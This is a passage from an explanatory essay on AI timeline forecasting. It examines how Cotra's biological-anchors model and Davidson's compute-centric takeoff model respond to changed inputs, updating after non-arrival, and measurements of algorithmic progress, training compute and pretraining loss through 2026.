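The choice of milestone can matter more than either of these limits. An AI that can do all cognitive tasks must be able to do the hardest one, so the requirement for all tasks is at least as high as for any single task. If the mean in the worked example refers to all tasks, Davidson's best guess of four OOMs for the effective FLOP gap puts the mean for 20% of them at 31. The chance of reaching that lower milestone by 2030 is then about 30% at the slower growth rate, compared with 11% for all tasks. A forecaster could therefore think, without contradiction, that AI with a huge economic effect might well arrive within ten years but that full automation very probably won't.

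This is partly why the AI Futures Model gives much earlier dates for the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's distribution for this narrower requirement has a lot of probability just above today's level of compute, where Cotra's 2020 distribution had little.

### How much should years without arrival change a forecast?

Each year without arrival rules out the levels of compute that developers reached that year. The forecaster removes them from the distribution and scales up the rest so that it again adds to 100%. If F(t) is the original probability below the level reached by year t, the chance of arrival between years s and t, given no arrival by s, is

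(F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)).

A reader of Cotra's 2022 revision applied this formula to its probabilities of 35% by 2036 and 50% by 2040. If transformative AI has not arrived by 2036, the chance that it arrives in the next four years is (50 − 35) / (100 − 35), or 23%, which the reader thought was quite high.

Suppose that, in the starting case of the worked example, compute grows at the slower rate and 2030 comes without arrival. The forecaster removes the 11.8% of the bell curve below 10^29.06, and every remaining level becomes about 1.13 times as likely as before. The median date moves only from late 2040 to the start of 2042, because the forecaster expected a decade without arrival. A forecaster who began with a mean of 29 would have given arrival by 2030 a probability of 43%, and would have to move the median date further, from 2031 to 2036.

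In the starting case, the chance of arrival within the next five years rises from 3% in 2020 to 17% in 2030. By 2030, compute is closer to the middle of the bell curve, which outweighs the lack of success so far. A forecaster with this distribution should therefore consider a short timeline more likely after ten uneventful years, though people sometimes treat repeated disappointment as evidence that AI will remain distant.

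The opposite can happen if the forecaster has no opinion about how far away AGI is. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), treated each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial that could have produced AGI, defined there as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/N, then after n failures the chance on the next trial is

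1 / (N + n/v).

The number v determines how quickly failures lower the estimate, and Davidson usually set it to 1. By the end of 2020, there had been 64 failures:

| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next year after 64 failures | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/66 | 97% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 39% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 18% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 6% |

Past failures to build AGI change the estimate less when the initial chance was low, because they are less surprising. Davidson's central value for the first-year chance is 1/300, which gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence for a low probability by 2036. In this framework, a forecaster gets below about 5% only if they expected from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. Other evidence about how far away AGI is could also justify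 a low figure.

Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the largest training run as a trial. The chance per trial is then set before any calendar data is considered, and faster growth in compute means more trials per year: about 129 if compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and 238 if it grows 10.7-fold. This is another form of the density-times-growth argument, since each 1% increase is the same fraction of an OOM. His central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 15%, partly because he gave half the weight to a later starting date, which leaves fewer failed trials to count.

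In both versions, each failure lowers the estimated chance that the next trial will succeed, whereas the annual chance in the bell-curve example rises for decades because the curve represents a belief about where the requirement probably lies. Davidson's framework deliberately leaves out such beliefs. Davidson acknowledged that this makes its near-term probabilities too high, because AI in 2020 was plainly far from AGI. Davidson also considered versions in which researchers must achieve several things in sequence. In these, the annual chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades it is within a factor of two of the simpler model's, because neither model includes information about how many steps are left.

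Cotra's distribution already allowed for the fact that nobody had trained a transformative model. To avoid counting that evidence twice, Davidson's program left the requirement unchanged when it redrew inputs that implied too much automation.

Evidence about the pace of progress can change a short timeline much faster than the mere fact that automation hasn't arrived yet. After the release of OpenAI's GPT-5, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged full automation of AI research in under three years to be about half as likely as before, even though nobody had expected it to have arrived already. A forecast of arrival within three years implies rapid progress in the meantime, so a few months of slower progress can count heavily against it, while a forecast for the 2050s is compatible with almost any result from those months.

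## Which assumptions produce short timelines?

Cotra and Davidson released their models as programs, so readers who disagree with an input can change it and run the forecast again. Davidson's model also has a web page where anyone can enter their own values (Epoch AI, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*). Three forecasters who changed the inputs to one of the two models got central dates between 2028 and 2036. When researchers put forecasts from a tournament into Cotra's model, the median moved later, to about 2090.

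### Hobbhahn's changes to the biological anchors

Hobbhahn revised Cotra's inputs in 2022. The change with the largest effect was probably lowering the amount of computation a transformative model does, from ten times a human brain's (Cotra's median) to about a third of it (Hobbhahn's best guess). Hobbhahn thought human brains might be bigger than an AI would need, because people learn from little data and can't pool the experience of many copies. By Cotra's formula for the neural network anchors, the lower estimate reduces training compute by about 2.7 OOMs, because a smaller model does less work on each example and needs fewer examples. At Cotra's pace of 0.39 OOMs a year, that alone shortens the timeline by about seven years.

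Hobbhahn also expected algorithmic efficiency to double every 1.3 to 1.6 years, where Cotra had assumed 2 to 3.5. Cotra had relied on image recognition data, and language models seemed to be improving faster. The data also left out gains from compilers and software libraries, and any help from AI itself. Hobbhahn cut the combined weight of the evolution and genome anchors from 20% to 4%, arguing that modern training methods are far more efficient than natural selection and that bytes in a genome don't plausibly correspond to parameters. Hobbhahn made one change that pushed the forecast later, expecting the price of computation to halve every 2.8 years instead of every 2.5, but later called this probably wrong.

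With these inputs, the median moved from 2052 to 2036, and the year by which the probability reaches 10% moved from about 2032 to about 2025. A more aggressive version, with 40% of the weight on the short-horizon anchor, had a median of 2032. Hobbhahn's own median at the time was 2041, to allow for wars, financial crises and other things the model leaves out. By December 2023, Hobbhahn thought even the aggressive version was too slow. Its assumed rate of algorithmic progress, a doubling every 1 to 1.3 years, was slower than Epoch AI's later estimate of a threefold gain each year, which is a doubling every seven or eight months.

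All these dates are for when a developer could train the model. Hobbhahn guessed that the model might take up to four more years to be built and to transform the economy.

### Kokotajlo's settings for Davidson's model

In 2023, Kokotajlo suggested three changes to the best-guess scenario in Davidson's report, in the discussion of the post that introduced it, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. The main change lowered the requirement for AGI from 10^36 FLOP to 3×10^29 FLOP. That was the median he had in mind about two years earlier, when he wrote a story about how he expected the next five years to go.

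Kokotajlo also narrowed the effective FLOP gap from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. With a requirement as low as 3×10^29 FLOP, Davidson's original gap would imply that an AI trained with 3×10^25 FLOP could do 20% of cognitive tasks. OpenAI used about that much to train GPT-4, which fell far short of 20%. Third, Kokotajlo doubled Davidson's r, the returns to software research, from 1.25 to 2.5. He thought the higher value fitted the evidence better. Davidson had reached 1.25 by halving an estimate.

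With these settings, AI can do 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and explosive growth begins in mid-2028. Narrowing the gap delays AGI if nothing else changes, so the early date comes mainly from lowering the requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude. But Kokotajlo already expected it around 2028, and he took the requirement from his own earlier thinking, so the result shows that his story was consistent with Davidson's economics but isn't independent evidence for the date.

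### The 2025 re-run

John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update: crunch time* (2025) also started from Davidson's best-guess scenario, in which AI could readily automate the whole economy by about 2040. It changed two inputs and reported the effect of each.

The first change was to the growth rate of effective compute. Crox calculated that the program's default settings implied growth of about 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data showed about 12-fold. Astral Codex Ten gives 3.6 and 10.7 for the same comparison. Crox describes the new pace as five times faster, based on the yearly multiples. However, how soon compute reaches the requirement depends on growth in orders of magnitude per year, which is 2.7 times faster.

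The second change was to the requirement, which Crox inferred from what AI could already do:

1. The best AI systems of late 2024 used about 10^27 effective FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms. For Meta's Llama 3.1, Crox worked this out from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. For OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Crox guessed the number of parameters from the prices the companies charged.
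2. These systems could automate perhaps 2.5% of AI research tasks.
3. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes about 6 OOMs. From 2.5%, about 5.3 remain.
4. Multiplying 10^27 by 10^5.3 gives a requirement of about 2×10^32 FLOP.

The dates for full automation are:

| Growth of effective compute | Requirement of 10^36 FLOP | Requirement of 2×10^32 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 2040 | 2032 |
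| 12-fold a year | late 2034 | late 2028 |

Lowering the requirement brings the date forward by eight years at the slower growth rate and by six at the faster one. Faster growth brings it forward by between five and six years with the high requirement but only three or four with the low one, because less growth is needed to reach it. Scott Alexander attributes the date of about 2030 to Epoch AI's growth figures alone, but in Crox's results those figures alone give a date of late 2034.

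Growth in physical compute would probably matter more if it could continue at the faster pace in the model. Crox modeled the extra growth by having the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run rise faster, but Davidson's program caps that share at 10%. The share reaches the cap around 2029 at the original pace and would reach it almost four years earlier at Crox's, after which growth in physical compute slows sharply.

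### How firm is the 2.5%?

Crox estimated that 2024 systems could automate 1–10% of AI research. One piece of evidence was a METR test in which those systems matched human researchers who had about four hours, at roughly a tenth of the cost, though people improved more than the AIs when both had longer. Crox also guessed that researchers would pay at least as much for AI tools as 1% of their work is worth, which is a little over $400 a month for a researcher who earns $500,000 a year. The test result and the guess suggest that the share was above zero, but they don't measure it.

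Crox found that the requirement doesn't depend much on this guess. Almost any small share gives a similar answer because, on the curve Davidson chose, AI goes from 0% to 5% of tasks with only four times more effective compute. The requirement depends far more on how much compute it takes to go from 1% to 100%. If that gap is 8 OOMs instead of 6, and AI can do 1% of tasks today, the requirement is 10^35 FLOP, only one OOM below Davidson's original figure. The re-run thus replaces a guess about the requirement with a guess about the gap, plus an estimate of where AI is now. This is an improvement because forecasters can update the starting point as AI gets better, but most of the distance to full automation is still a guess.

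Crox then used a spreadsheet to work out three scenarios, ignoring any help from AI until about a year before full automation.

| Scenario | Share of AI research tasks in 2024 | Gap from 1% to 100% | Growth after 2024 | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 OOMs | no slowdown | end of 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 OOMs | compute slows from 4-fold to 2.5-fold a year, algorithms slow slightly | 2027 or 2028 |
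| Conservative | 1% | 8 OOMs | compute slows to 1.5-fold a year, algorithms improve 1.5-fold | 2035 or 2036 |

The headline date of 2030 is roughly the average of the dates from these three scenarios. Crox didn't assign probabilities to them or repeat Davidson's 10,000 simulations, so the re-run doesn't provide a new probability of arrival by 2030.

### The scenarios in December 2026

The aggressive scenario has less than a month left, and AI can't yet do every task in the economy.

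The conservative scenario has also proved wrong, but it was too slow rather than too fast. It has AI not speeding up AI research much until the early 2030s, yet in November 2026 METR and AI Futures Project estimated that research at Anthropic had already accelerated markedly.

The central scenario is closest, though AI research seems to be ahead of it. Crox expected AI to be able to do about 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025 and at least 20% by the end of 2026. Kwa's estimate for January 2026 was 25–50%, which is nearer to the aggressive scenario's figure of over a third for 2025 systems. In the central scenario, the pace of AI progress barely changes in 2026 and 2027 and rises sharply only in 2028, when AI can do more than 80% of the research, but the acceleration at Anthropic came earlier.

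This is good evidence against the conservative scenario's assumption about research, but weaker evidence for full automation by 2028. Crox used the share of AI research tasks to set the requirement for all economic tasks, while treating AI research as somewhat easier to automate than the rest. If other work is much harder to automate, full automation could come years after 2028 even if the automation of AI research is ahead of schedule.

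### What happens with the tournament's inputs?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Some of the questions corresponded to inputs in Cotra's model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar used the superforecasters' median answers for those inputs.

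The superforecasters expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra had assumed $1 billion for 2025. They expected spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years and the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years. Cotra's model used 2.5 years for both. The superforecasters' rates imply that physical compute grows by about 2.8 orders of magnitude between 2024 and 2050, compared with about six over a similar period at Cotra's rates. The superforecasters were more optimistic only about algorithms, where they expected efficiency to double every 1.6 years, but their question was about a narrow image-recognition test on which progress is probably easier.

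With these inputs, Cotra's model gives a 3% chance by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 60% by 2100. Setting each input to the fast end of its 90% confidence range raises the 2030 figure to 6%, and the slow end lowers it to 1%. Spending growth had the largest effect of the inputs Hadshar could compare. Many forecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiple, while Cotra worked backward from what a company might pay for a transformative model.

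Spending and computation per dollar soon exceeded these forecasts. According to Epoch AI estimates that Hadshar cites, by 2023 a developer had spent more than $35 million on a training run, and a dollar bought more computation than the top of the superforecasters' range for 2024. Spending on the largest runs has since grown about 2.5-fold a year, by Crox's figures. The 2090 date is therefore still useful for testing the model's sensitivity, but it is no longer a serious forecast.

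The tournament had no question about the compute requirement, so Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution. A low enough requirement would allow a very short timeline even with the same slow inputs. The superforecasters' direct answers suggest that they doubted more than the pace of spending. They gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while the model with their inputs gives about 35%. Part of the difference comes from the definition, since the tournament required world output to rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, while the model only estimates whether a developer could afford the training run. The rest presumably comes from doubts about the model's premise or its compute requirement.

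### Measured inputs and guessed inputs

The table lists the four cases. Where a forecaster changed several inputs without reporting the effect of each, the date reflects all the changes combined.

| Case | Input | Old value | New value | Reason | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn, Cotra's model | Model's computation relative to the brain | 10 times | about a third | brains learn from little data | 2036 instead of 2052 |
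| | Algorithmic efficiency doubles every | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | faster progress in language models | |
| | Weight on evolution and genome anchors | 20% | 4% | better search than evolution, doubtful link to genome size | |
| Kokotajlo, Davidson's model | Requirement | 10^36 FLOP | 3×10^29 FLOP | his own earlier median | mid-2028 instead of 2040 |
| | Effective FLOP gap | 10,000-fold | 100-fold | a low requirement leaves less room | |
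| | Software returns | 1.25 | 2.5 | his reading of the data | |
| Crox, Davidson's model | Growth of effective compute | 2.5-fold a year | 12-fold a year | Epoch AI's estimates | late 2034 instead of 2040 |
| | Requirement | 10^36 FLOP | 2×10^32 FLOP | guess that AI could do 2.5% of research tasks | 2032 alone, late 2028 with faster growth |
| Tournament, Cotra's model | Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | modest multiples of current costs | about 2090 instead of 2050 |
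| | Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | doubts about new kinds of hardware | |
| | Cost of largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | costs at the time | |

Spending and hardware prices are the best-measured inputs, which is why the tournament's errors showed up within a year. Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. Epoch AI's estimate uses few data points, combines different tests and can't fully separate better algorithms from better training data. Estimates of software returns depend on that estimate and on a count of research effort. The share of tasks AI can do, the gap and the weights on Cotra's anchors are mostly matters of judgement.

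Of these assumptions, the compute requirement has the widest range. Kokotajlo, who wrote most of the explanation of the framework in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, called it the "most subjective factor" in Cotra's model. His value and Davidson's differ by 6.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Compute would cover that gap in about six years if it grew 12-fold a year, and in about 16 years if it grew 2.5-fold. By comparison, assuming annual growth of 10.7-fold rather than 12-fold adds about five months to the time needed to cover nine OOMs. In Davidson's simulations, lowering the median requirement by five OOMs brought the median date forward by ten years.

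Until an AI can do all the tasks, forecasters can only estimate the requirement by extrapolating from what AI can do with the compute used so far. Kwa's estimate provides a rough second point on Crox's curve. At 12-fold annual growth, effective compute rose from 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2024 to about 10^28 a year later. If AI could do at least 20% of research tasks by then, Davidson's gap of four OOMs puts the requirement at most at about 10^32 FLOP, close to Crox's figure. With a gap of six OOMs, which is within the range Davidson considered plausible, the requirement could be as high as 10^34 FLOP, which effective compute would reach almost two years later at the same growth rate.

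## How fast have compute and algorithms grown?

Forecasters can now check the growth rates in Cotra's and Davidson's models against several years of data. The table breaks down Scott Alexander's comparison on Astral Codex Ten, in which effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

| Component | Assumed factor per year | Measured factor per year | Assumed OOMs per year | Measured OOMs per year |
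|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 | 0.56 | 1.03 |

The assumed figure for physical compute is 3.6 divided by 1.3. Alexander finds that both models were close on spending and on the price of computation, and says they more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Neither allowed for longer training runs. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which accounts for about three quarters of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. Physical compute alone grew as fast as the models had predicted for compute and algorithms combined.

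Growing from GPT-3's 3×10^23 FLOP in 2020 to Cotra's projected 4×10^26 FLOP in 2025 requires an increase of about 4.2-fold a year, slightly more than Epoch AI measured. After 2025, physical compute in Cotra's projection grows only 1.9-fold a year. So up to 2025, Cotra's figures for physical compute were, if anything, a little high, and the error came from algorithms.

The uneven growth also helps explain why Crox's re-run compares 2.5-fold with 12-fold growth. Cotra's effective compute grows about 5.5-fold a year until 2025 and 2.5-fold a year afterwards, averaging about 3.6-fold. Growth in Davidson's program also eventually slows to 2.5-fold a year. The 12-fold figure appears to be the same threefold algorithmic progress that Alexander uses, multiplied by fourfold growth in physical compute instead of Alexander's 3.6-fold. Alexander's comparison is fairer to the forecasters because the 2.5-fold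 rate mostly applies to future years.

### One study of image classifiers

Cotra wrote that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had spent the least time on. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that her main source was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They took six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it performed as well as AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network. The 2019 model needed about 1/44 as much computation as AlexNet. Over the period, the computation needed halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year.

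Two other sources gave similar rates. On unchanged hardware, the running time of commercial software for a standard set of optimization problems halved about every 13 months over 21 years. Grace's older survey of six fields gave halving times of 13 to 36 months, according to Christiano.

Cotra then lengthened the halving times to between 2 and 3.5 years. Hernandez and Brown had studied a narrow problem with a clear score, which many researchers could work on directly. No transformative model existed to work on, so improvements would have to come from work on other systems. Halving the compute needed to train one might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra warned that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and expected many readers to change it.

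Cotra's adjustment explains less of the error than the study itself does. If Cotra had kept the study's 16-month halving time, the assumed annual rate would have been 1.7-fold instead of 1.3-fold, which covers only about three tenths of the distance to 3.0 in orders of magnitude. Alexander attributes the rest to algorithms improving at very different speeds depending on how hard the target is. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the big savings, while much more remained to be found at the frontier.

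Cotra's reasons were sensible in 2020, but language models made the first one less relevant. These models turned out to be general enough that work on them counted as progress toward a transformative model, and companies had a strong incentive to speed up that work.

### How do researchers measure algorithmic progress?

A better training method lets a model reach each level of capability with less training compute. On a plot of capability against training compute, this shifts the whole curve to the left. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the size of this shift the compute efficiency gain.

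Nobody runs the experiment that the definition involves. To show that today's methods are 1,000 times as efficient as those of 2020, a developer would have to train a 2020-style model with 1,000 times as much compute as a modern one. Researchers instead extrapolate from small models or compare models that reached the same level of performance in different years.

The threefold rate in Alexander's comparison matches the one in a 2024 Epoch AI study led by Anson Ho. The study used models from 2012 to 2023 and focused on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Its data end before reasoning models arrived, so it is good evidence about the past decade but can't show whether the rate has changed since.

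Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured finished models instead. Any one benchmark covers a narrow range, since early models score almost nothing on a hard test and recent ones score nearly 100% on an easy one. They therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale by fitting the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On this scale the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The paper's estimate of algorithmic progress is about sixfold a year.

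One likely reason for the higher figure is that benchmarks test a model after all its training, so they capture improvements in later stages, such as reinforcement learning, that a study of pretraining excludes. If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year and physical compute grows 3.6-fold, effective compute would grow about 22-fold a year, twice Alexander's figure.

The highest estimates are for catch-up, meaning how much less compute it takes each year to reach a level of capability that another model has already reached. A 2025 analysis put the reduction at about 60-fold a year. For each of several scores on a benchmark index, it fitted a line through the models that had each reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The resulting rates ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year. The 60-fold figure is their average, calculated with subjective weights, and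 their median was 16-fold.

One critic blamed the result on Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3, models whose developers were widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Leaving both out lowered the average only to 44-fold and didn't change the median. The critic withdrew that objection but still considered the method unreliable because its results were so scattered. The critic and the analyst disagreed less about what would happen next. The critic predicted that the compute needed to match a September 2025 DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold within a year, which the analyst thought quite likely. The analyst's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

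Even if the catch-up rate is right, it doesn't belong in a forecast of full automation, because the first developer to reach a new level has no better model to learn from. A follower can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and knows from the start that the goal is achievable.

### Gains that depend on scale

Some methods help more as training runs get larger, which complicates all these estimates. *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested individual improvements. The most important was the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the paper found that a transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM with 10^15 FLOP of training compute and 28 times as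 efficient with 10^17. Extrapolating to the compute used when the transformer appeared in 2017 gave about 91 times.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical post revised in February 2026, argues that Epoch AI's method can count the effects of larger models as algorithmic progress. Suppose developers had switched to the transformer in 2018 and then only made their models larger, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew another tenfold by 2025. The method would show algorithmic progress of about 1.4-fold a year, even though nobody had improved an algorithm after 2018.

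The post's author roughly estimates that other improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year, not counting a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. Cotra assumed about 30% a year for algorithmic progress as a whole. The post's author, who claims no expertise in training language models, agrees that better data and reinforcement learning also matter, but doubts that they produce a steady exponential gain in efficiency.

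The post tests its account on nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. The post divides the saving as follows:

- cheaper hardware: 6 times
- better learning algorithms: 5 times
- code that makes better use of the chips: 2.5 times
- better training data: 8 times

The split between hardware and other gains is partly guesswork. Excluding hardware, the gain is about 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is faster than Cotra assumed but slower than threefold a year, and it applies to a model that is tiny by current standards.

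Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. The post suggests that this may count some progress twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and connecting them lowers the usable share of their capacity from 60% to 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%. If the company counts their work as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts the full capacity of the new chips, multiplying the two overstates the growth in effective compute.

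A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists improvements the post missed or underrated. One is Muon, a newer optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters during training), which roughly doubles efficiency by itself. The reply also compares published model families on a common-sense test and finds a more than tenfold gain without distillation or synthetic data. So the post's estimate for learning algorithms is probably too low. The post's point about scale is stronger because it comes from Gundlach's experiments.

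The distortion also depends on how often developers measure progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3×10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company records about a 3.3-fold gain. If it tested the new algorithms at the 2025 scale of 10^25 FLOP, it might find that the old ones needed 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match them, a 2.5-fold gain. The two estimates are close over a single year, but they can differ far more over a decade in which training compute grows by several orders of magnitude.

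Effective compute is the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency, so as long as compute keeps growing at its recent pace, a forecaster can mostly ignore how much each contributed. The formula treats the two as independent, but if growth in compute slowed, some of the measured algorithmic progress would disappear too.

### Anthropic's disclosures

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders must estimate it. Anthropic disclosed some information about its own in December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, or error in predicting text, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to a Chinese account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few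 years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took much less.

These numbers are surprisingly small. If training compute had grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3, the largest run of 2026 would use about 6.5×10^26 FLOP. Most of that year's Claude models used less than a sixth of this, and less than a quarter of what Cotra had projected for the largest run of 2025. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning doesn't explain the difference, because the Anthropic figure includes it. A reply there points out that the figure describes only "most" models, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

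In a statement that Willison (2025) recorded in March 2025, Anthropic said that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took less than 10^26 FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It also said that future models would be much bigger.

Kaplan's account attributes more of the growth to algorithms than the figures at the start of this section do. With threefold algorithmic progress and 3.6-fold growth in compute, algorithms contribute 46% of the combined growth, measured in orders of magnitude. With the sixfold estimate they contribute 58%, which fits the word "dominated" better. The true share at Anthropic could be higher, since the company thinks outsiders have generally overestimated its training compute. Overestimating a model's training compute fourfold makes its training look four times less efficient than it was.

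Anthropic may be unusual. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, although it can't see their data. But Grok 4 also suggests that the largest training run doesn't always produce the best model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

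Kaplan thinks that a developer with no limits on its research could stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10^26 FLOP. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource, because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. According to Transformer, companies run many experiments to find the best training method before they commit to a long and expensive run.

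The total supply of compute is still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over the year to November 2026, and that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. In the same month, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that the computing power of the AI chips Broadcom ships for Google had doubled between the second and third quarters, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips.

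Kwa's model, which also assumed 2.6-fold growth, treats compute as an input to both research and training. That seems closer to how Anthropic uses compute than a model that counts only the size of the largest training run.

### Can one number still stand for capability?

Kaplan published the loss figures in a debate with OpenAI, whose chief scientist had proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes later. The table combines Kaplan's examples, as 机器之心 reports them, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

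| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Losses can't be compared between the two companies' models, because each company uses its own test data. Among OpenAI's models, o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. If the index has roughly the same scale as Epoch AI's, 22 points is about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace.

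GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is less capable, so calculating effective compute from loss would rank the two in the wrong order. The Direct Approach has the same problem because it estimates ability from loss, although its defenders could reply that it is only meant to give an upper bound on the compute needed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in between came from later training and the move to reasoning models.

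Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times as fast as the rate of about 0.022 a year from 2022. Capability scores haven't accelerated nearly as much. Earlier, ability rose while loss stayed flat, so the relationship between the two hasn't been constant.

The sudden fall may not show a lasting change in the pace of research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Projecting the 2026 rate forward as a new trend would be risky.

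Benchmark scores avoid the problem with loss because they include any gains from reinforcement learning. But putting ability on a single scale is still a simplification, as Ho and colleagues accept. Their formula underestimates how well Claude models do on a coding benchmark and overestimates how well several of them do on one that uses images, probably because Anthropic has concentrated on code.

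There is also no reliable way to convert the gain from reinforcement learning into FLOP. Nobody knows how much larger GPT-4o's pretraining run would have had to be to match o3, or whether any amount would have been enough. GPT-4.5, a larger model with a clearly lower loss, closed less than half of the gap. Part of reasoning models' advantage also comes from using more inference compute.

Effective compute can still serve as a rough scale if forecasters define it by what finished models can do. But it then loses some of the appeal of being easy to count, and its measured growth rate depends on the period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that its capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, with the change coming at about the time reasoning models arrived. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, also from Epoch AI, found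 that the best fit was a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. A forecaster can reasonably extrapolate the steeper trend, with some caution, but extrapolating an average rate that includes the jump would wrongly assume that the jump repeats every year.

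## How much could AI speed up its own development?

Most estimates of algorithmic progress come from years when people did nearly all the research. As AI takes over more of that work, algorithms may improve faster, which would make the next AI better at research and speed up progress further. Davidson's model includes this feedback, which Cotra's 2020 report leaves out.

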